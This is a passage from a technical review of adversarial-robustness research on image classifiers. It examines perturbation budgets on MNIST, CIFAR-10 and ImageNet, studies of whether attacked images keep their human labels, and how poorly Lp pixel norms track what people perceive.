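Preprocessing adds a third scale. Goodfellow's best-known example fooled the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's preprocessing. On a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 0.0039, so a reader who assumed that scale would think the change was almost two brightness levels instead of one. Goodfellow's paper also attacked CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.1. That would be about 26 levels on the 0 to 1 scale, but the preprocessed values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the change was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

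Applying a budget in the wrong units can easily change a result. Suppose a network divides its inputs by 0.25 before the first layer. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, then becomes about 0.125 in the network's units. If a researcher forgets the conversion and applies 0.031 after the division, the attacker can change each pixel by only 2 brightness levels instead of 8, and the network looks much more robust than it is.

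### Solving MNIST by rounding

The near-binary pixels that Goodfellow used to justify a large budget also make that budget easy to defend against. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.3 raises a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lowers an inked one from 1 to 0.7. A classifier that first rounds every value to 0 or 1 restores both pixels. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the rounding threshold of 0.5.

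Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6%, about 47 out of 784, lie between 0.2 and 0.8. They took an ordinary network, with no adversarial training, and rounded its input pixels to 0 or 1. A many-step attack with full knowledge of the network then caused an error rate of at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained network under their strongest attack.

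Schott and colleagues repeated the comparison with more attacks. Rounding is hard to attack because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which leaves a gradient-based search with no direction to follow. They replaced the missing gradient with an approximation and added attacks that need no gradients. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network classified 0% of the digits correctly, a network with rounding 64%, and Mądry's network 88%. The result from Tramèr and colleagues therefore probably overstated how well rounding works, but rounding alone still produced most of the gain in accuracy.

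Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry's defence does not perform much better than rounding pixel values. The median distances support this, since a change of 0.34 or less is enough to make both Mądry's network and the one that uses rounding misclassify half the digits. But when changes are limited to 0.3, Mądry's network is still 24 percentage points more accurate.

That network had learned something close to rounding. Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each had a single non-zero weight and output a copy of the image in which every value below some threshold became zero. Small changes to a dark pixel therefore had no effect on the rest of the network. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, a simple attack still fooled it on every test image. Rounding may have worked better because it flattens both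 dark and bright values, while their filters flatten only the dark ones.

Rounding requires no knowledge of what a 3 or a 7 looks like, so a high score on MNIST at 0.3 is weak evidence that a network has learned the shapes of digits. Tramèr and colleagues know of no equally simple trick for ImageNet, and they suggest this may explain why the success on MNIST was so hard to repeat there.

### How much the choice of budget matters

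Schott and colleagues warned that a fixed threshold can bias results, and they plotted accuracy against budget for six models. The table below gives each model's clean accuracy, its accuracy at 0.3, and the L∞ budget at which its accuracy falls to 50%. Their own model, ABS, learns what each digit typically looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. Binary ABS adds a rounding step. The nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the most similar training image.

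| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.3 | Budget at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 0.19 |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 0.23 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 0.44 |

At 0.3, Mądry's network beats Binary ABS by 11 points. At 0.35, its accuracy is below 50%, while that of Binary ABS is still above. So adding 0.05 to a budget that nobody had justified changes which defence comes first. The order of the weaker models also depends on the budget. Nearest neighbour beats ABS at 0.3, but at 0.2 ABS is above 50% and nearest neighbour is below. Schott and colleagues admit that gradients are hard to compute for their models, which may make the models look better than they are, so the exact crossing points are uncertain.

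The accuracy of Mądry's network drops from 88% to 50% when the budget rises from 0.3 to 0.34, a difference of about ten brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same sharp fall just beyond the budget they trained on. Adversarial training doesn't train a network to withstand perturbations outside the ball, so defences end up being built for the benchmark's budget as well as measured by it.

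Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a fixed budget ε became robust only to that ε, so even smaller changes could fool them. This is probably because the one-step attack moves every value by the full budget, so the network never sees smaller changes during training. They recommended drawing a new budget at random for each training image, between 0 and 16. Mądry's many-step attack starts from a random point inside the ball, and networks trained on it did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the training budget.

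The choice of budget matters much less for networks without a defence, because any of the usual budgets is large enough to show that such a network is fragile. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a many-step attack cut a normal ImageNet network's accuracy from 78.3% to 23.3% at 2/255, 5.5% at 4/255, 1.8% at 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255.

Testing at several budgets can also expose a weak attack. Under a one-step attack, the accuracy of the same kind of network rose from 27.2% at 8/255 to 29.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the one-step attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the network.

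The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had no fixed budget and instead scored each defence by the smallest L2 change that fooled it, averaged over the images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry and reports that it placed first among about 2,000 submissions, with a mean distance 11.41% above the runner-up's.

Fixed budgets are nevertheless still the usual practice. In 2026, Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and that year's comparison with human categorisation used ImageNet networks trained at 4/255. Results are harder to compare when papers depart from the convention. Pasque and colleagues' standard adversarially trained network misclassified 3.2% of MNIST digits under a many-step attack, against 10.7% for Mądry's. But they allowed changes of 0.1 rather than 0.3, so the lower error rate doesn't show that their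 network was more robust.

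## Whether every image within the budget keeps its true label

Robust accuracy compares a network's answer on an altered image with the label of the original. If an attack turns a 3 into something that people read as a 5, a network that answers "5" is marked wrong and one that answers "3" is marked right. Researchers have tested whether this happens within the usual budgets by measuring how far apart differently labelled images are and by asking people to label altered ones.

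### Distances between differently labelled images

The most reassuring evidence is from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They used four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's classes. For every training image, they measured the L∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

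| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

If the smallest distance between differently labelled images is greater than 2ε, the balls around them don't overlap. Yang and colleagues found that this was true of all four datasets with real labels, after setting aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, where 2ε was 16 brightness levels, the closest pair differed by 54 at some value. On MNIST the smallest distance was 0.737, which is greater than 2ε for their budget of 0.1 and for the more common 0.3, but not for 0.4.

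They also proved that separated classes allow a perfectly robust classifier. Let 2r be the smallest distance between classes, and let the classifier give each image the label of the class with the nearest member. Suppose x has label y and the attacker moves it to x′, at most r away. Class y then has a member within r of x′, namely x. For any image z of another class, the triangle inequality gives

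$$d(x',z) \ge d(x,z) - d(x,x') \ge 2r - r = r$$

so no other class is closer, and the answer is still y. Neural networks can apparently represent such a function too. When Yang and colleagues let a CIFAR-10 network train on the test images, it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on them at 0.031. They concluded that the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from current training methods and not from the data.

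None of this shows what people would call the images inside the balls. The classifier in the proof gives every nearby image the original's label, and the proof defines that label as correct. On MNIST, the nearest differently labelled image is on average 0.99 away, so balls of radius 0.49 around such a pair don't overlap. But a change of 0.49 can leave a digit only five brightness levels from its background, nearly the uniform grey that a budget of 0.5 allows, and the proof would still count the original label as correct.

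The L∞ distance between two photographs also depends on the single value that differs most, which may have nothing to do with what the pictures show. This is why random labels also pass the 2ε test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They fail it on the other two datasets in the table, where some images are identical or nearly so. The test therefore mostly detects near-duplicates with different labels. Yang and colleagues ran the random-label experiment to show that real classes are further apart than random ones, and the table supports that conclusion.

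### Images made to mislead people

The more direct test is to alter images within a budget and ask people what they show. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, did this with 399 people in three online studies, one for each of L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw ordinary adversarial examples, which fooled one of Mądry's networks but were not meant to mislead people. The last group saw images that the researchers had changed by a similar amount, with the aim of misleading both people and the network.

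For L0, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, watching the network's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. For L2 and L∞, the team ran gradient attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs for each norm. They used SSIM, a measure of the structural similarity of two images, to guide these attacks towards high similarity for the ordinary examples and low similarity for the misleading ones.

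| Change | Unaltered images | Made to fool the network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the original label. The most striking result is for L0, where the hand edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784. People evidently saw a different digit, because they were almost as confident in their answers as they were with unaltered digits (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale).

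Papernot and colleagues allowed up to 112 altered pixels, and their participants still read most of the digits correctly. The two findings are compatible because Papernot's attack chose the pixels that most affected a network's output. An L0 ball contains both those images and the hand-edited ones, and the first premise has to hold for all of them. Schott's later budget was 12 pixels, about a third of what the hand edits used, and the study provides no evidence about changes that small.

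The CIFAR-10 results don't transfer to today's budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in the literature and chose 6 themselves. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, where the different pixel scale probably made it a smaller change. At these budgets people's confidence fell to about 3 out of 5, which suggests that many of the pictures had become unclear without becoming recognisable as something else. Sharif and colleagues conceded that it may be impossible to fool people at lower budgets.

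### Turning one digit into another within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested MNIST at the budgets that defences really used. They were looking for invariance adversarial examples, altered images whose true label has changed while the model's answer has not. The relevant quantity is the size of the smallest change that gives an image a new true label:

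$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a different label}\}$$

If the budget is below ε\* for an image, every image in the ball around it has the same true label. If the budget is larger, some image in the ball has a different true label, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere in it.

No formula gives the label a person would assign to an image, so Tramèr and colleagues approximated the search with other images in the dataset. To alter an 8, their program takes the training images of other digits and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants them and resizes them, since none of these changes should turn them into a different digit. It then picks the result closest to the 8.

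For L0, the program marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the scale and groups them into clusters. Often only one cluster changes the digit. For example, adding one stroke may turn a 3 into a 5, while the other differences are just variations in handwriting. The program tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model, a network trained to produce digits, to pick the result that looks most like the new class. This halves the number of altered pixels on average.

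The L∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The program chooses a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves each pixel's value as far towards the target's as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit.

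| Attack | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated (about 26 pixels) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so careless answers don't explain these rates. The rates are minimums, because a better search or a more patient editor might have changed more labels. The first premise is therefore false for MNIST at 0.3, and at 0.4 it fails for most images.

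A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on every relabelled image, and the usual scoring would mark each change as an error. If 26% of the balls of radius 0.3 contain such an image, its robust accuracy could be at most 74%, yet Mądry's network scored 88% in Schott's tests. The 74% is rough, since it rests on 13 out of 50 hand-altered digits, but the gap suggests that some of the progress on MNIST at 0.3 consisted of learning to ignore changes to the true label. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models can break published defences, still uses 0.3 as a standard value for MNIST.

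### A valid proof of the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several networks on the relabelled images and measured how often each network's output matched the human label. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network matched it on 33% of the images, the ABS model on 14%, and Binary ABS and Mądry's network on none. At 0.4, the ordinary network matched it on 51% and Binary ABS on 8%, although Binary ABS has a conventional robust accuracy of 60% at that budget. The sets of images were small, but the pattern also appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger budgets matched the human labels less often, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than one with no adversarial training.

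They also tested a network with certified robustness, whose designers had proved that it keeps its correct answer on at least 87% of test images under every L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but it covers only the network's answers. People's answers changed, so by the earlier arithmetic a classifier that always agreed with them could have scored no more than about 12% at this budget.

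Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial problem to explain how such a network can still do well on ordinary test images. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is always +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is always +1 or −1. It has almost nothing to do with the label in the real world, but its sign nearly always matches the label in the tidied-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature gets nearly everything right on that dataset, and no change of up to 0.99 can alter its answer. But an attacker can reverse the true label by changing the first feature by just over 0.5. The classifier's robust accuracy at 0.99 is therefore close to 100%, even though it never agrees with the true label on the attacker's examples.

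MNIST has features of this kind. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though it tells you little about digits in general. Changes of 0.4 don't disturb this clue because the pixels are nearly binary. The digits are also centred and straightened, so even an unlimited number of them might never include an image like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by also rotating and shifting the digits during training. This raised agreement with people, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary one.

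Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, later had ten people relabel 500 of the automated images and concluded that the program's labels were unreliable. When they retrained an ordinary network on the 500 images with the program's labels, its clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when they used people's labels. Tramèr's rates come from people's labels, so this problem doesn't affect them.

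Rauter and colleagues also confirmed the trade-off. On Tramèr's hand-made images, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 80.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3. Training on both kinds of adversarial example at once achieved 71.0% agreement on the hand-made images and 79.0% robust accuracy at 0.3, compared with 88.9% robust accuracy for adversarial training alone.

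### Why no simple distance follows the true label

One response is to look for a better distance than an Lp norm. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people's labels if, for every image x, all images with the same true label as x are closer to x than any image with a different label. They proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier by showing that either one can be turned into the other.

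Given an aligned distance d, we could build a classifier from one example of each class, so ten images for the ten digits. The classifier gives a new image x the label of the example closest to x under d. That label is always correct because, by the definition of alignment, the example with the same true label as x is closer to x than the other nine are.

Conversely, if we have a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Every image is then closer to all the images of its own class than to any image of another class, so this distance is aligned.

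Lp norms are far from meeting this standard. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch, which was an L2 change of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible. A network that is robust to every L2 change of that size must give the pineapple image the same label as the original. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

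The lemma is less damaging to threat models than it may sound. Alignment applies to all pairs of images, however different, so two photographs of frogs in different ponds must be closer to each other than either is to any photograph of a toad. The first premise requires only that the ball around each test image contain no image with a different true label. An L∞ budget of 1/255 surely meets that condition on photographs, and finding it did not require solving image recognition. The lemma does rule out a simple distance whose balls could grow to include every label-preserving change and no others. With Lp norms, researchers have to choose between a small ball that leaves out many label-preserving changes and a large one that includes some changes that alter the true label.

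### CIFAR-10 above the standard budget

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to be robust at large budgets. They expected the same trade-off on photographs once networks improved.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ranges of L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They hold that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible and do not change the label. At 16/255, some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. They see no practical value in robustness at 32/255, because many images have changed class at that size. They base these judgements on example images, not a labelling study. For SVHN, they put the limit of imperceptible change at 4/255, half the budget that Yang and colleagues had used.

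Addepalli and colleagues also observed that, in their examples, high-contrast images kept their class even under large changes, while low-contrast ones lost it sooner. A pale bird differs only slightly in brightness from a pale sky, so a fixed budget can erase much more of it than of a black dog on snow. A single budget for a whole dataset will therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

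Whether an image keeps its true label also depends on the network under attack. Attacks on an ordinary network tend to produce what looks like noise, whereas attacks on a robust network tend to produce features of the other class. Addepalli and colleagues give a theoretical reason, using a model in which one feature carries the true label and many weak features correlate with it. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, so an attacker can fool it without changing the feature that people use. A robust classifier doesn't rely on them, so the attacker has to change the feature that carries the label. As defences improve, the images that defeat them should therefore be more likely to have a different true label from the original.

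Label changes also interfere with training. Addepalli and colleagues show an image of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255, but adversarial training still labels it a frog. When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, four existing methods lost between 5 and 16 percentage points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy at 8/255 too, so changed labels can't fully explain the loss.

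Their own method gives a cleaner comparison. It relaxes the requirement to predict the original label on the images most likely to have changed. When they removed this relaxation and a related step that generates attacks people are unlikely to notice, clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, and conventional robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. We would expect this if networks achieve robust accuracy at 16/255 partly by ignoring real changes, though differences of two or three points could have other causes.

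### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The standard budget of 8/255 is the hardest case to decide. The most detailed evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They investigated in two ways why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset had stalled near 70% while clean accuracy was close to 100%.

The first was to predict how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generative models of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of the formulas is

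$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A second fitted line converts loss into robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the loss comes to about 0.68 and the accuracy to about 74%. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish but the 0.48 remains, and accuracy levels off at about 90%. Another of their formulas has 0.52 as its last term, which would put the ceiling nearer 87%.

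The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71%, and the best on Bunzel's 2026 list has 75.28%. Bartoldson's group estimates that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, though any forecast over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses how much training data robust classification needs, and a shortage of data could explain some of the low robust accuracy. But in the formula more data helps only up to the ceiling, so the last 10% needs another explanation.

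Bartoldson and colleagues tested how accurately people label attacked images. AutoAttack had defeated their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. If we assume that people would have been right about the other 7,371 attacked images, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's was 85.31%.

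The attack accounts for only about six of the missing 9.5 points. If the overall average was 90.46%, the three people were right about roughly 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the originals, so the same people must have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the unaltered pictures. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to make out even when unaltered. Those mistakes account for the other three or four points. The two figures of 90% therefore match partly by coincidence, or else the ceiling in the formula also reflects pictures that were unclear from the start.

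Bartoldson and colleagues sorted the 2,629 attacked images into valid and invalid. An image was valid if at least two of the four raters, counting GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack seems to have turned the image into a recognisable animal or vehicle of the wrong class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. The first premise therefore failed for nearly 3% of the test set if we count only images that gained a new true label, and for about 7% if we include those that lost their label without gaining another.

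Three raters are a small sample, and these were not very independent because they came from the team that proposed the idea. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images online so that others could add their answers. The 7% figure may also be too low, because the premise covers every image in the ball and this study looked at only one per ball, which an attack had chosen for its effect on a network. Sharif's team, at 0.1, and Tramèr's, on MNIST, had tried to mislead people directly, but nobody in this study did.

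Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports something similar on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had defeated a defence at 8/255. Most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is weak evidence because there were only two images, the audience chose from a short list of classes, and Fort had co-designed the defence, which looks better if people make the same mistakes.

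These findings contradict Addepalli's view that 8/255 is safe, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A problem that affects 7% of images is easy to miss in a page of examples. Addepalli's networks were also weaker, with robust accuracies of about 50% to 58%. According to the theory in the same paper, attacks on weaker networks should change fewer labels.

A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is therefore no longer a sensible goal on CIFAR-10. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images almost reached it. If that score is accurate, the network would have to give the original label to nearly all of the 727 invalid images, including those in which people see a different animal.

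Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the 727 images that an attack can make invalid. On the remaining 9,273, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the list of dropped images comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on a stronger network would need different and probably more convincing changes, and someone would have to label the results again.

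## How well pixel distance predicts what people see

The second premise in the argument linking the ball to security is that images in the ball look unchanged. Papers usually call the changes "imperceptible", which can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

A change is undetectable if people can't tell the altered image from the original even when they compare the two. It is inconspicuous if the altered image doesn't look suspicious to someone who sees it without the original. It is harmless if it doesn't change what people think the picture shows.

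Slight grain across a photograph may be obvious next to the original but inconspicuous on its own, because the picture looks as if someone took it in poor light. A bright sticker on a stop sign is conspicuous, but drivers still read the sign. People misread the hand-edited digits of Sharif and colleagues almost as confidently as they read unaltered digits, so those edits were probably inconspicuous even though they changed which digit people saw.

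Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only which label people chose. Finding out whether airport staff would notice a traveller in disguise, for example, would require testing whether an observer can reliably tell altered images from ordinary ones. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject the requirement that an adversarial example be imperceptible. Under that requirement, nobody could make one for people, because a change that alters a person's answer also alters what that person perceives.

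The usual justifications for perturbation budgets use different standards for an acceptable change. Goodfellow's argument from sensor precision concerns undetectable changes. Kurakin's remark that people would see a perturbation of 16/255 as slight noise at most concerns inconspicuous ones, and Papernot's test of whether people could still read altered digits concerns harmless ones.

### What pixel norms leave out

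An Lp norm depends only on the sizes of the individual changes, so it stays the same if we rearrange the entries of δ or flip some of their signs. Suppose we change every value in a mid-grey picture by 8 brightness levels. We could brighten the whole picture, add random noise, or draw alternating light and dark stripes. These changes have the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but people would not find them equally visible.

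One reason is that the eye's sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine a pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark bars that fit into one degree of the visual field. People are most sensitive at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree and can't see patterns finer than about 50 or 60.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures 224 pixels wide that covered about 6 degrees of visual angle, or 37 pixels per degree. At that size, stripes one pixel wide have about 19 cycles per degree, well past the peak of human contrast sensitivity. Stripes four pixels wide have about 4.7 and are much easier to see at the same contrast. If a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture fills the same space, even its finest stripes have only about 2.7 cycles per degree. When a viewer steps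 back from the screen, every pattern has more cycles per degree, but the Lp norms of a perturbation stay the same.

The visibility of noise also depends on its surroundings. Texture hides noise of a similar scale, an effect vision scientists call masking, so moving noise from grass to a clear sky makes it more visible without changing its Lp size. The eye also responds more to relative differences than to absolute ones. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their attacks took advantage of dark regions, where a small change can look larger.

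Where people look also affects what they see, because vision is sharp only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that an Lp norm treats all pixels the same, although pixels on edges and on the main object matter more to people.

### Equal distances, unequal appearance

Engineers who compress and transmit images faced this problem long before researchers studied adversarial examples. Their standard error measure is mean squared error, the squared L2 length of the change divided by the number of values. Two altered versions of a picture with the same mean squared error are therefore at the same L2 distance from the original.

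*Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) criticised mean squared error as a measure of visual quality. The best-known demonstration uses one photograph distorted in several ways, each with the same mean squared error. A version with added noise can look only slightly worse than the original, while blurred or heavily compressed versions at the same distance look much worse. Wang and Bovik wanted engineers to know that they had alternatives, not to abandon the measure. The demonstration needs distortions large enough to see, so it isn't evidence about very small perturbation budgets.

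The failure in the other direction is more extreme. Sharif and colleagues show two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that another team had rotated and shifted slightly. People would call them the same pictures, but their pixel distances from the originals are enormous:

| Measure | Slightly rotated and shifted pictures | Maximum possible | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | at least 3,010 | 3,072 | no standard |
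| L2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | at least 0.87 | 1 | 0.031 |

Moving a picture one pixel to the right can produce an L2 distance more than 31 times the usual budget and an L∞ distance about 28 times the usual budget. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. One pixel at the edge has changed by the whole range, so the L∞ distance is 1, though the viewer sees the same edge in almost the same place.

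Gaziv and colleagues put the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130, which is 34% of the maximum at their image size (388). The slightly rotated CIFAR-10 pictures differ from their originals by at least 29% of the maximum. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but by this measure a small rotation moves a picture nearly as far as replacing it with an unrelated one. A larger perturbation budget could not fix this, because changes with an L2 length of only 6 had already misled people about what CIFAR-10 pictures showed.

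### When people notice a change

The most direct test of pixel norms against human vision comes from Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. They first surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth did so on the unsupported assumption that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

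Sen and colleagues then tested a generous version of the assumption, which requires the same p to work for all images but lets each image have its own threshold. If it holds, people should notice every change whose Lp size is above the image's threshold and none below it.

The experiment used three photographs from ImageNet (a panda, a macaw and a cat), each 299 by 299 pixels, and ten kinds of change. Eight kinds shifted a chosen set of values by the same number of levels, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The set could be a single value, 288 values, a central square of 30,603 values or all 268,203. Some changes affected only red and others all three colours, and the changed values were scattered, in a block or around the animal's eyes. The other two kinds were noise patterns from standard attacks on a neural network.

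Participants started from the original picture and pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They stopped when they thought the picture had become just noticeably different, and they could go back to check the original. Some trials contained a sudden, obvious change to catch people who weren't paying attention. Of the 68 people recruited online, 42 passed these checks.

No value of p makes Lp distance match what participants noticed. In the cat image, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values when each changed by 62 levels, but 37 levels were enough when the values were around the eyes. For a given number of levels, these two changes have the same Lp size for every p. In the panda image, participants needed 57.5 levels to notice a change to 288 red values, but only 31 levels when the change covered all three colours of 96 pixels, which is also 288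 values.

In the panda picture, people noticed a change to the central square at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. A change of 8 levels to the whole picture is larger in every Lp norm than a change of 6 to the square, but it was harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

The results for another pair of changes show how the norms fail. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to a block of 288 values at 35 levels, and a change to the central square at 12. If a norm matched perception, it would give the two changes the same size at that point. Sizes here are in brightness levels, except for L0, which is a count:

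| Norm | Block: 288 values by 35 levels | Square: 30,603 values by 12 levels | Square divided by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 288 | 30,603 | 106 |
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| L3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 0.34 |

L1 gives far too much weight to the number of altered values, and L∞ gives it none. For this pair, the two sizes are equal at p ≈ 4.4. A similar comparison on the panda, between 96 scattered pixels and the square, gives p ≈ 2.8, so the p that makes the sizes equal depends on the picture and the kind of change.

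Sen and colleagues compared the norms overall by measuring how much each norm's values varied, relative to the norm of the original photograph, across all the pictures at which participants had stopped. A perfect measure would not vary at all for a given photograph. The L3 norm varied least, less than L1, L2, L∞ and three alternatives to pixel norms, including SSIM. But it still varied a lot, and almost nobody working on adversarial examples uses it.

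In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had people pick the altered images that looked closest to an original. Their choices were largely consistent with one another but could differ from a ranking by L1 distance, so disagreement between people doesn't fully explain the failures of pixel distance.

In the same experiment, the median participant noticed one-step attack noise on the panda at an L1 size of 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels per value. For many-step attack noise on the macaw, the threshold was an L2 size of 1,049, or about 2 levels per value if spread evenly. The usual ImageNet budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and 3 for L2 allow about the same amounts per value, so they are near the point at which an attentive person with access to the original notices the change. Budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 are probably above it.

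This is a strict test, though, and it used only three photographs. The participants knew that a change was coming, whereas a real inspector may never see the original, as Sen and colleagues point out. The participants' thresholds measure when a change becomes detectable, and a change could be considerably larger and still be inconspicuous.

### Intermediate norms and capped L1 changes

Two papers from 2026 look for norms or limits that produce less visible attacks. Both used only computed measures and had no human participants.

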